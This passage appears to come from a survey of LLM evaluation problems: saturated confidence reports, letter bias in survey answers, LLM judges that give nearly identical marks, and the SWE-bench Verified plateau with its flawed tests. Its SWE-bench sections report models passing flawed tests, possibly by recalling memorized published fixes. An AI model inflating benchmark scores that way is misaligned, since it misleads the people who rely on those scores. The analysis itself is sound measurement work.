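The last column of the table is the main evidence that the reports still carry information about correctness, despite their clustering. A model that reports only 90, 95 and 100 can still report 90 more often when it is wrong. The column gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5, and the six models score between 0.74 and 0.88.

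For Gemini, however, the published figures cannot all be right. Out of every 1,000 questions, it answers 780 correctly. It reports a confidence of 100 on 684 answers, of which 540 are right and 144 wrong. So 144 of its 220 wrong answers have the highest possible confidence, and a right answer can at best tie with them. Even if all its other reports separated right from wrong perfectly, the AUROC would be 0.57, not the published 0.79. Using the separate figures for the three tests raises the limit only to 0.64. The limit for Qwen3-30B is also below its published score.

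*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides independent evidence from the answers and confidence reports of 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an AUROC of 0.765, close to Dai and Wang's figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.806, and GPT-5.4 had only 0.649. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 0.498, no better than chance. Most of the models' confidence reports gave some indication of whether their answers were correct, but the strength of that signal varied widely, and a few had almost none.

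In the first version of the atlas, a parser error also made the open model GPT-oss-120B look unusual, with widely varying confidence and an AUROC of only 0.530. The parser filled in 50 whenever it failed to find a confidence in the reply. This produced 980 of the 1,500 reports, and the model had never given that number. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.800, though this figure is uncertain because those replies are not a random sample of the questions. Cacioli had concluded from the low score that training methods matter more than size, and withdrew that conclusion.

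In small models, nearly all confidence reports can fall close together. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven such models 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7 per cent of their reports were 95 or higher, and two models never reported less than 50. Confidence averaged across the models still tracked question difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50, so the reports contained some information about difficulty, although most of any one model's reports were too similar to be useful.

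A model's reported confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* describes an experiment in which a model answered a question, reported its confidence, and later had to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In one of them, Gemma 4 31B, pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with confidence also changed its later choices.

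This is evidence that the reports reflect an inner state, though one closer to a readiness to stand by the answer than to an estimate of its truth. The response scale can hide such a state almost completely. On one of the two tests, Gemma 4 reported 100 on more than 98 per cent of questions when asked for a number, but when it chose from ten verbal labels, its reported confidence varied with its later choices.

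### Three ways of asking

If a confidence report measured something stable in the model, different ways of asking should at least rank the questions in a similar order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on small Qwen2.5 models. One prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100. Another offered five labels, from certain to no idea. A third offered a bet in which the model could pass for no points or answer, gaining one point if right and losing two if wrong.

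The threshold, set before the test, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. The number and the labels correlated at 0.126, the labels and the bet at 0.247, and the number and the bet at −0.069. The last correlation is slightly negative and close to zero, so the number was no use for predicting whether the model would bet.

Saturation accounts for some of this. The models reported 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and numbers that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. But the bet exposes a plainer contradiction. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns it on average

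*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

points, which is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds. A model that was really 90 per cent sure should always answer. Among the cases with reports of 90 or higher, the models passed 26.8 per cent of the time. These models have at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the much larger ones in the commitment experiment were more consistent, so the result may not carry over.

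Ghosh and colleagues also found that good and poor confidence signals can score nearly the same on a common metric. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and measures how far each group's accuracy is from that confidence. After statistical adjustment, three signals had nearly the same error: 0.036 for the models' verbal labels, 0.037 for a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and 0.043 for agreement among ten sampled answers. On questions where all three were available, however, agreement among samples was twice as good as the labels at separating right answers from wrong ones. The labels had low calibration error because they stayed near the models' average accuracy, just as a forecaster who predicts the average chance of rain every day would have low error.

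### Survey answers and the letter A

An earlier case of answers that hardly varied involved surveys. Researchers had begun giving opinion polls to language models and comparing the results with those of different groups of people, to find out whose views a model reflects. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, checked this method on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each letter.

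Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, and nearly all answer no to the question about having given birth in the past year. But each *base model*, a model that had only learned to continue text, spread its answers about as evenly on one question as on the other. Larger models spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, which seemed to be an effect of size.

The cause was mostly the option labels. Many models, especially small ones, tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. Model size then no longer had an effect, and the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly across the options on every question.

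Suppose a model chooses A 90 per cent of the time regardless of the content. It will appear to be 90 per cent male when "male" is listed first and 90 per cent female when "female" is first, which averages to 50 per cent. Shuffling the order turns any preference for letters alone into an even split, so the test produces that result when the question has no influence on the answer.

This had an odd consequence for the question of whose views the models reflected. For a model whose answers are evenly split over *k* options, one standard measure of its distance from a group of people is

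distance = log<sub>2</sub> *k* − *H*,

where *H* is the entropy of the group's answers. Nothing about the model appears in the formula. On a yes-or-no question, a group that splits 55 to 45 is 0.007 bits away and a group that splits 90 to 10 is 0.53 bits away. It makes no difference which answer the majority favours, so two groups with opposite majorities can be equally close. The model will seem to represent whichever group answers most evenly.

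Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in opinion surveys, using about 1,500 questions from American polls and 2,300 from international ones. The pattern offers another possible explanation for a well-known 2023 result from Santurkar and colleagues, who reported that base models were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic, and that models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the polls they used, the first groups' answers were nearest to an even split, and those of widowed people and people over 65 were furthest from it.

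The census questions are a slightly unfair test, because a model has no sex or health insurance to report, so an even split is a reasonable answer. That objection doesn't apply to the opinion surveys. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American population, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

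In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave nine models two versions of each question. Some of the changes between versions, such as adding a leading phrase, are known to sway people, while others, such as typing errors, are known not to. No model responded as people do to every type of change, and typing errors significantly changed the answers of all nine.

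### Current models as survey respondents

The label problem is much smaller in recent large models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy (2026)* reports a check in which several models answered the same questions many times, with the options in both orders. In 83 per cent of cases, a model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, and the average bias towards the first option was about two percentage points. GPT-5-mini was an exception, favouring the last option by 23 points on yes-or-no questions and the first by 16 points when asked to restate its view.

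Small models' answers still depend on the order of the options. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions (2026)*, reversing the answer scale moved the average response of Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators (2026)* reports that some current models, including ones that reason at length, still lean strongly towards yes or no. Shuffling the options is therefore still a sensible precaution.

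The main problem now is that simulated people are too much alike. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. Among the real people, the facts in the description accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in answers. In the simulated answers, the same facts produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation. Real people with the same profile disagree, and the models largely left that disagreement out. Asking the models again restored only 12 per cent of it. The models' answers correlated at less than 0.3 with those of the individuals they were imitating.

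Newer releases are not clearly better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a Lithuanian workplace survey that 263 employees had completed. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its simulated employees matched the real ones on properties such as the spread of answers and the correlations between questions. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score reliably higher in any line.

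The scoring may partly explain the lack of progress. As a positive control, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored a second sample of 100 real employees, and it got a lower score than the best models. With samples of this size, the score evidently cannot distinguish a very good imitation from real people, so the best models may have reached the test's ceiling. A ceiling would not explain why some new releases scored lower than old ones.

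Scores are less likely to hit a ceiling when models must predict individuals' answers, and models do poorly on this test. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of respondents to two large surveys, one American and one international. None of the four predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical method. Shuffling the answer options would not fix this, because the missing variation is between people with the same description, and the model is given only that description.

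## Model graders that give almost everything the same mark

When language models give marks out of ten, the marks cluster much as their reported confidence levels do. Researchers use LLM judges to grade essays, summaries, legal advice and explanations of what part of a neural network does. In *single-answer grading*, the judge reads one question and one answer and gives a mark. In *pairwise comparison*, it reads two answers and picks the better one. Grading a hundred answers individually takes only 100 judgements, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

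A grader's marks are useful only if they differ when the answers do. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models took the written qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official committee marked their answers, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked the same answers, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

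| Script by | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |

Each grader gave all three scripts the same mark for the use of legal provisions, so you have to read the scripts to tell which grader was at fault. The committee found that they misapplied provisions, cited some that do not exist, or merely repeated those in the case file. The committee's total marks ranged over 29 points and GPT-4o's over five. Three scripts and one model grader are too few to establish how common this is, and these scripts were so fluent that even the committee at first took them for sound judgments.

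### Why the marks pile up

One reason graders give almost everything a high mark is that most answers from current models look good when judged alone. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, use this to explain why some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of another.

Another cause is a preference for round numbers. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 marks that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to news summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. Most were between 70 and 100. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and hardly ever gave a mark below 60, so in practice the scale had far fewer than 100 points.

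The third cause is the way researchers read the mark. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a judge about to write a mark has a probability for each mark on the scale. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely mark and discards the rest. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two answers:

| Mark | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely mark | Expected score |
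|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.20 |
| Answer B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 | 8 | 7.25 |

Both answers get an 8. The *expected score* multiplies each mark by its probability and adds the results:

expected score = Σ *s* · *p*(*s*).

For A this is 0.7 + 4.8 + 2.7 = 8.20, and for B it is 1.2 + 2.45 + 3.6 = 7.25. The judge's probabilities did differ between the answers, but the procedure hid the difference. If one mark were drawn at random for each answer according to its probabilities, A would score higher than B 65 per cent of the time, tie 30.5 per cent of the time and score lower 4.5 per cent of the time.

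*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two distributions can have the same most probable mark but different expected scores. The proof shows only that such cases exist. Different distributions can also have the same expected score, since a certain 8 and an even split between 6 and 10 both average 8. If a judge puts 99 per cent of its probability on 8 for every answer, averaging recovers almost no difference between the answers.

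The expected score dates back at least to G-Eval, a grading method from 2023. Stureborg and colleagues could not copy it exactly, because OpenAI did not release the probabilities for its best models, so they drew ten marks for each summary and averaged them. They compared the results with experts' marks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. With averaging, GPT-4's tau rose from 0.339 to 0.397 on a 1–5 scale but fell from 0.428 to 0.389 on a 1–10 scale. The single marks were drawn with almost no randomness and the averaged ones with a lot, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

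### Carry-over between criteria

People often ask a model grader for several marks on one text. Asking for them all in one reply is cheaper, but the model then writes each mark with the earlier ones in its context. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 mark summaries this way, first for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), then for consistency (whether the facts match the article), and then for two other qualities. Its coherence and consistency marks had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

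Squaring these correlations shows that one mark accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in the other for GPT-4, and 10 per cent for the experts. Some correlation is reasonable, since a bad summary may be bad in several ways. But GPT-4's second mark added almost nothing to the first, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence of a summary's quality.

The order of the criteria also affected accuracy. When GPT-3.5 marked coherence first, its marks had a tau of 0.400 with the experts' marks. When it marked coherence third or fourth, tau was 0.359 or 0.368. Using a separate prompt for each criterion would avoid this problem, but it would cost several times as much.

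### Ties and ceilings in newer judges

Girrbach and colleagues tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. They reported *strict agreement*, the share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher mark, and *lenient agreement*, which also counts ties as correct. Subtracting strict from lenient agreement gives the share of ties, and subtracting lenient agreement from 100% gives the share of pairs marked in the wrong order.

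| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale removed many ties, but with very different results for the two judges. Llama's correct orderings rose by 11 points and its wrong ones by about 4. InternLM's correct and wrong orderings both rose by between 17 and 18 points, which is what would happen if the ties were broken at random. A wider spread of marks therefore doesn't prove that a judge can tell better answers from worse ones.

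The marks also varied between runs. When each judge marked the same response ten times with some randomness, even the most consistent judge gave its most common mark only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (February 2026), Son, Yang and colleagues gave judges a harder task, marking ten solutions to each of 70 research-level mathematics problems. A human expert wrote one solution to each problem, and language models wrote the other nine, of which four were correct and five were wrong. The prompt included a detailed rubric for a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for a complete and rigorous solution. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale. The marks from Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B were concentrated near 10, although half the solutions were wrong.

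This test works as a positive control because the solutions are known to differ. Given the same solutions and rubric, another family of judges spread its scores widely while the Qwen judges' scores clustered near the top, so the ceiling effect comes from the Qwen judges and not from the solutions.

### A scale from 6.2 to 7.2

Researchers who use different scales usually convert the marks to a common one first:

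normalized mark = 100 × (mark − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

This assumes that a judge uses every scale the same way. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with 13 scales and 17 judges. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks and then marked its own answers on every scale. The marking prompts differed only in the two ends of the scale.

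On a 0–5 scale, the judge gave full marks to 78.9 per cent of the answers. Many deserved them, since some of the benchmarks are mathematics tests that the model mostly gets right. But the average was also high on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, at 97.4 out of 100 after conversion. It fell to 89.9 when the judge used a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, and to 88.3 with one from 0.3 to 0.7. Across all the scales, 14.2 per cent of marks differed by more than 10 points from the mark for the same answer on the 0–5 scale. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run on the 0–5 scale would measure.

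The largest shift came in a separate test of where the ends of the scale fall. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5 per cent of marks moved by more than 10 points from their values on a 0–100 scale. The judge's most common mark was 7.0, which it gave 58.5 per cent of the time, and conversion turns that into

100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80.

On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, the judge gave a 7 even more often, 77.9 per cent of the time, but there a 7 converts to 100, and only 16.0 per cent of marks moved by more than 10 points. Both scales are one point wide, but 7 is the top of this one and falls just short of the top of the other. A maximum that isn't a round number does no harm if a number the judge often gives lies close enough to it. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, for example, a 2 converts to about 95, and the marks stayed fairly steady.

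The same test probably contains a small artifact of its own. Kim and colleagues report that 57.7 per cent of marks on the 6.2–7.2 scale moved by more than 20 points. But a 7.0 converts to 80, so it can't have moved by more than 20 unless the same answer scored below 60 on the 0–100 scale, which should be rare for an answer so near the top. Marks other than 7.0 are too few to make up 57.7 per cent easily. Rounding in computer arithmetic could explain the figure, because it makes 7.0 − 6.2 very slightly less than 0.8, so a fall from 100 to 80 counts as more than 20 points. This doesn't affect the 81.5 per cent figure, because a fall of 20 is well above its 10-point threshold.

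### Stable rankings and stronger judges

Rankings often stay the same when the level of the marks changes, so one reply to these results is that the level hardly matters. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark the work of eight models on six scales, the average on Arena-Hard fell by nearly 10 points on the two worst scales, but the order of the models never changed. Son and colleagues rewrote their judges' prompt in two other styles, one with a 0–7 scale and one with only a correct-or-incorrect verdict. The rankings of solutions under the three prompts correlated at 0.912 to 0.961.

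Both results depend on averaging many marks. The ranking of eight models used each model's average over hundreds of answers, and the ranking of solutions used the average of 64 marks per solution. A user who asks for a single mark on one answer doesn't get the benefit of either kind of averaging. Son and colleagues also compared the prompts only on the GPT-OSS judges, the ones that already used most of the scale.

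A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. GPT-OSS-120B ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about 71 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Agreement between three prompts for the same judge is weak evidence of accuracy, because the prompts share most of that judge's faults. Surprisingly, the saturated Qwen3-235B did almost as well, at 69 per cent. Averaging 64 marks can separate solutions even when a judge nearly always gives a 9 or a 10, because the average depends on how often it gives each.

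For some purposes the level of the marks matters. With a pass mark of 50, GPT-4o would have passed all three Polish exam scripts, but the committee failed them all. Readers can't compare one paper's average of 80 with another's average of 90 on a different scale unless someone has checked how the judge uses both scales.

Stronger judges do tend to be steadier. Kim and colleagues compared the judges' marks on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales for answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. They also calculated the AUROC, which here measures how well the marks separate correct answers from wrong ones.

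| Judge | AUROC | Marks that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 94.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.841 | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 99.1% |

The exceptions are large. Llama-3.1-70B separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, yet nearly all its marks changed. Qwen3-8B was worse at telling them apart, but its marks were much steadier. It was also slightly steadier than the version four times its size. Steadiness and accuracy are separate properties, so anyone choosing a judge needs to test both.

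### Expected scores

The worked example suggests that expected scores should help whenever a judge's probabilities contain more information than its top mark alone. Girrbach and colleagues tried them on ten collections of answer pairs, breaking ties in the ordinary marks at random. Average accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4, from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Selene-1 70B, a model trained to grade. Qwen3 14B's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.64, so its probabilities were a worse guide than its written marks.

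Prometheus, another model trained to grade, scored 0.00 on all ten collections. Guessing would have scored about 0.50, so the zeros must be an artifact rather than a measure of its judgement. Girrbach and colleagues explain that it did not follow the prompt, which asked for a mark and nothing else.

Expected scores were less helpful for matching the marks that people or GPT-4 had given to single answers. The average correlation stayed at 0.59 for Phi-4, changed by 0.01 for Llama and Selene, and fell from 0.53 to 0.29 for Qwen3 14B. The method mainly breaks ties, which matters a great deal when choosing between two answers but very little when estimating how good one answer is.

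In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues instead counted how often a judge's marks conflicted with its own choices in pairwise comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using expected scores on a finer scale cut the conflict rate from 23.32 to 14.89 per cent. But two equal marks count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one of the answers in a direct comparison. Breaking these ties at random would remove half of those conflicts, so part of the improvement needs no extra information. On a 5-point scale, the new scores were closer than the old ones to the human-checked marks in only 51.77 per cent of cases.

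### Pairwise comparison

A judge that compares two answers directly can't simply give both an 8, but its judgments may contradict each other. It may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Wang and colleagues found at least one such contradiction in 24.33 per cent of groups of five answers when GPT-4o was the judge, and in 54.69 per cent when the judge was the small Llama-3.2-3B.

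Most of the contradictions involved ties, and the procedure created some of those ties. Researchers commonly ask about each pair in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever answer comes first, and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. Wang and colleagues instead added up the judge's probabilities for each verdict over both orders and chose the verdict with the highest total. This reduced GPT-4o's contradictions to 6.01 per cent, but its agreement with human-checked preferences rose only from 78.67 to 81.51 per cent.

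### Rubrics and reference answers

Model graders can give nearly identical marks even when a rubric states what each mark means. The Qwen judges had a detailed rubric for the mathematics problems and still gave marks near 10. GPT-4o likewise had the official criteria for the Polish exam.

A narrower instruction worked better in the study of scales, where Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of marks more than 10 points away from those on the 0–5 scale dropped from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent for mathematics problems, but only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, where "fully correct" has no clear meaning. Listing the permitted marks helped less. The 0–5 scale is a poor reference, however, because the judge gave full marks to most answers on it. Any prompt that pushes marks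 to the top will bring the two scales closer, whether or not the answers deserve high marks.

The order of the score descriptions in a rubric can also change a judge's marks. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. On one benchmark, this changed 23.6 per cent of GPT-4o's marks and 46.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's. The changes didn't make either judge worse overall, since agreement with human marks rose slightly for both, though barely for GPT-4o.

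*Reference answers*, which are sample answers that the judge sees with their marks, had a stronger effect. When the sample had a mark between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give similar marks to the answer they were grading. This *reference-answer bias* resembles copying error counts from a prompt, but the mark may not be the whole cause, because a sample marked 2 is also a weak piece of writing. Showing the same sample with different marks would separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the writing.

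A sample with full marks did not raise the judges' marks in the same way, and it generally gave the best agreement with human marks. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only full-mark samples. That is sensible where a good sample exists, though GPT-4o still graded the Polish exam poorly when it had the correct legal analysis.

For problems too hard to grade by reading, Son and colleagues scored a proposed solution by how often a model could solve closely related problems with known answers when given that solution as an example. The model did not mark the solution itself. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one from 71 to 80 per cent. The method needs related problems of the right difficulty. On easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B did better as an ordinary judge, because it could often solve the related problems whichever example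 it had seen.

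## Coding benchmarks where the leading models stopped near the same score

Researchers can test coding ability without a judge by running the code to see whether it works. Scores on these tests can still cluster. In early 2026, the best models from several companies all scored just above 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard coding benchmark.

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from an *issue*, a bug report or change request, that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, along with tests that already passed and should still pass if the patch broke nothing. The model never sees the tests,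 and the problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

The project's programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, without thinking of other patches that might solve the same issue. OpenAI tried to remove unfair problems by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

### The cluster near 80 per cent

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the record on the benchmark rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of developers' own figures from There's AI For That, has Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6 and MiniMax M2.5 at 80.2.

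With 500 problems and a true pass rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Gaps of less than one point are therefore too small to rank these models. But chance doesn't explain why so many of them scored near 80.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 88 results, nearly all obtained with the same *harness*, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. Three models from different companies solved exactly 391 of the 500 problems.

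| Time a programmer would need | Problems | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50% | 43% | 50% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| **All** | 500 | **78.2%** | **78.2%** | **78.2%** |

The exact tie is probably luck. Of the 88 results, 26 lie between 74.0 and 79.6 per cent, a range with only 29 possible scores, so some models were almost certain to tie. Changing the harness can also change a score by more than the record rose in those six months. GPT 5.5 got 82.6 per cent with the usual harness and 76.4 and 76.2 per cent with two others.

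### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

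In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the programmers' fix that the issue did not mention. In one issue, pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, was ignoring the type labels that Python programmers can attach to variables. The programmers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

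In another 26 problems, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven had miscellaneous flaws.

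### The ceiling at 83.6 per cent

A model that solved every sound problem and failed all 82 flawed ones would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The record of 80.9 per cent was less than three points below this ceiling, so the models may have converged because the benchmark left little room for higher scores.

The figure of 82 is uncertain. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, and some of those may also be flawed. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions the group's earlier estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90 and 95 per cent.

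The models also still failed many sound problems. GPT-5.2 solved 379 problems in Vals AI's test and failed 121. OpenAI found that it had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, flawed problems account for at most 51 of the failures, and GPT-5.2 failed about 70 sound ones. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different runs.

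The three models that tied at 78.2 per cent show a similar pattern. They solved nearly 90 per cent of the quickest problems but only about half of those that would take a programmer one to four hours. Flawed tests may be more common on long problems, since a bigger fix contains more details that a test can depend on. Even so, the plateau seems to reflect both the models' lack of skill and the limits of the benchmark.

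### Fixes the models had already seen

OpenAI first saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it was unlikely to solve. The tests for one problem, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning described such a parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The parameter was added in Django 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

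OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some problems. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced one fix from little more than the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the results show that contamination exists but not how much it raised any score.

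*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier studies that measured the problem. In one, models recalled file paths up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, compared with up to 53 per cent on outside projects. In the other, 32.67 per cent of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. The second finding is prompt leakage, which would help a model with no memory of the project just as much.

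### Scores above the ceiling

Newer models have scored well above 83.6 per cent. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had recorded 97.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 96.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sixteen models were above the ceiling, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models.

OpenAI counted 82 flawed problems among the benchmark's 500, which leaves 418 sound ones. Claude Opus 5 solved 485, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed problems. Even if only 25 problems are flawed, which is Epoch AI's lowest estimate, it must have passed at least 10 of them.

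The model could have done this by remembering the published fixes, or by guessing what the tests required, since a good programmer can sometimes infer a function's name from the conventions of the surrounding code. Or the auditors may have wrongly called some problems impossible. The total score doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does rule out 83.6 per cent as a hard limit.

Some of these models no longer fail more often on harder problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 problems that would take a programmer more than an hour, and its 18 failures were all on shorter ones. Flawed tests or memorized fixes for the long problems could produce this pattern. Claude Opus 5 still did worse on longer problems, solving 98 per cent of the quickest but 90 per cent of those that would take one to four hours.

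Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization affected the score of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9 per cent where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8. *SWE-bench*, an outside summary of the company's report on the model, says a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorized, mainly from code or comments that matched the original. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any compared model's patch looked memorized. At its reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15 per cent of the problems, depending on the version of the benchmark, and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points.

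This is good evidence that most of the lead did not come from reproducing memorized patches. The evidence is weaker for the flawed problems, because a model that had memorized only the name `get_annotation` could write the rest of the patch itself. The patch would look original, but it might pass the tests only because of that name.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. If SWE-bench Verified reported a separate score for its 82 flawed problems, a high score there would be a reason to look for memorized fixes.

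### Tests that pass wrong patches

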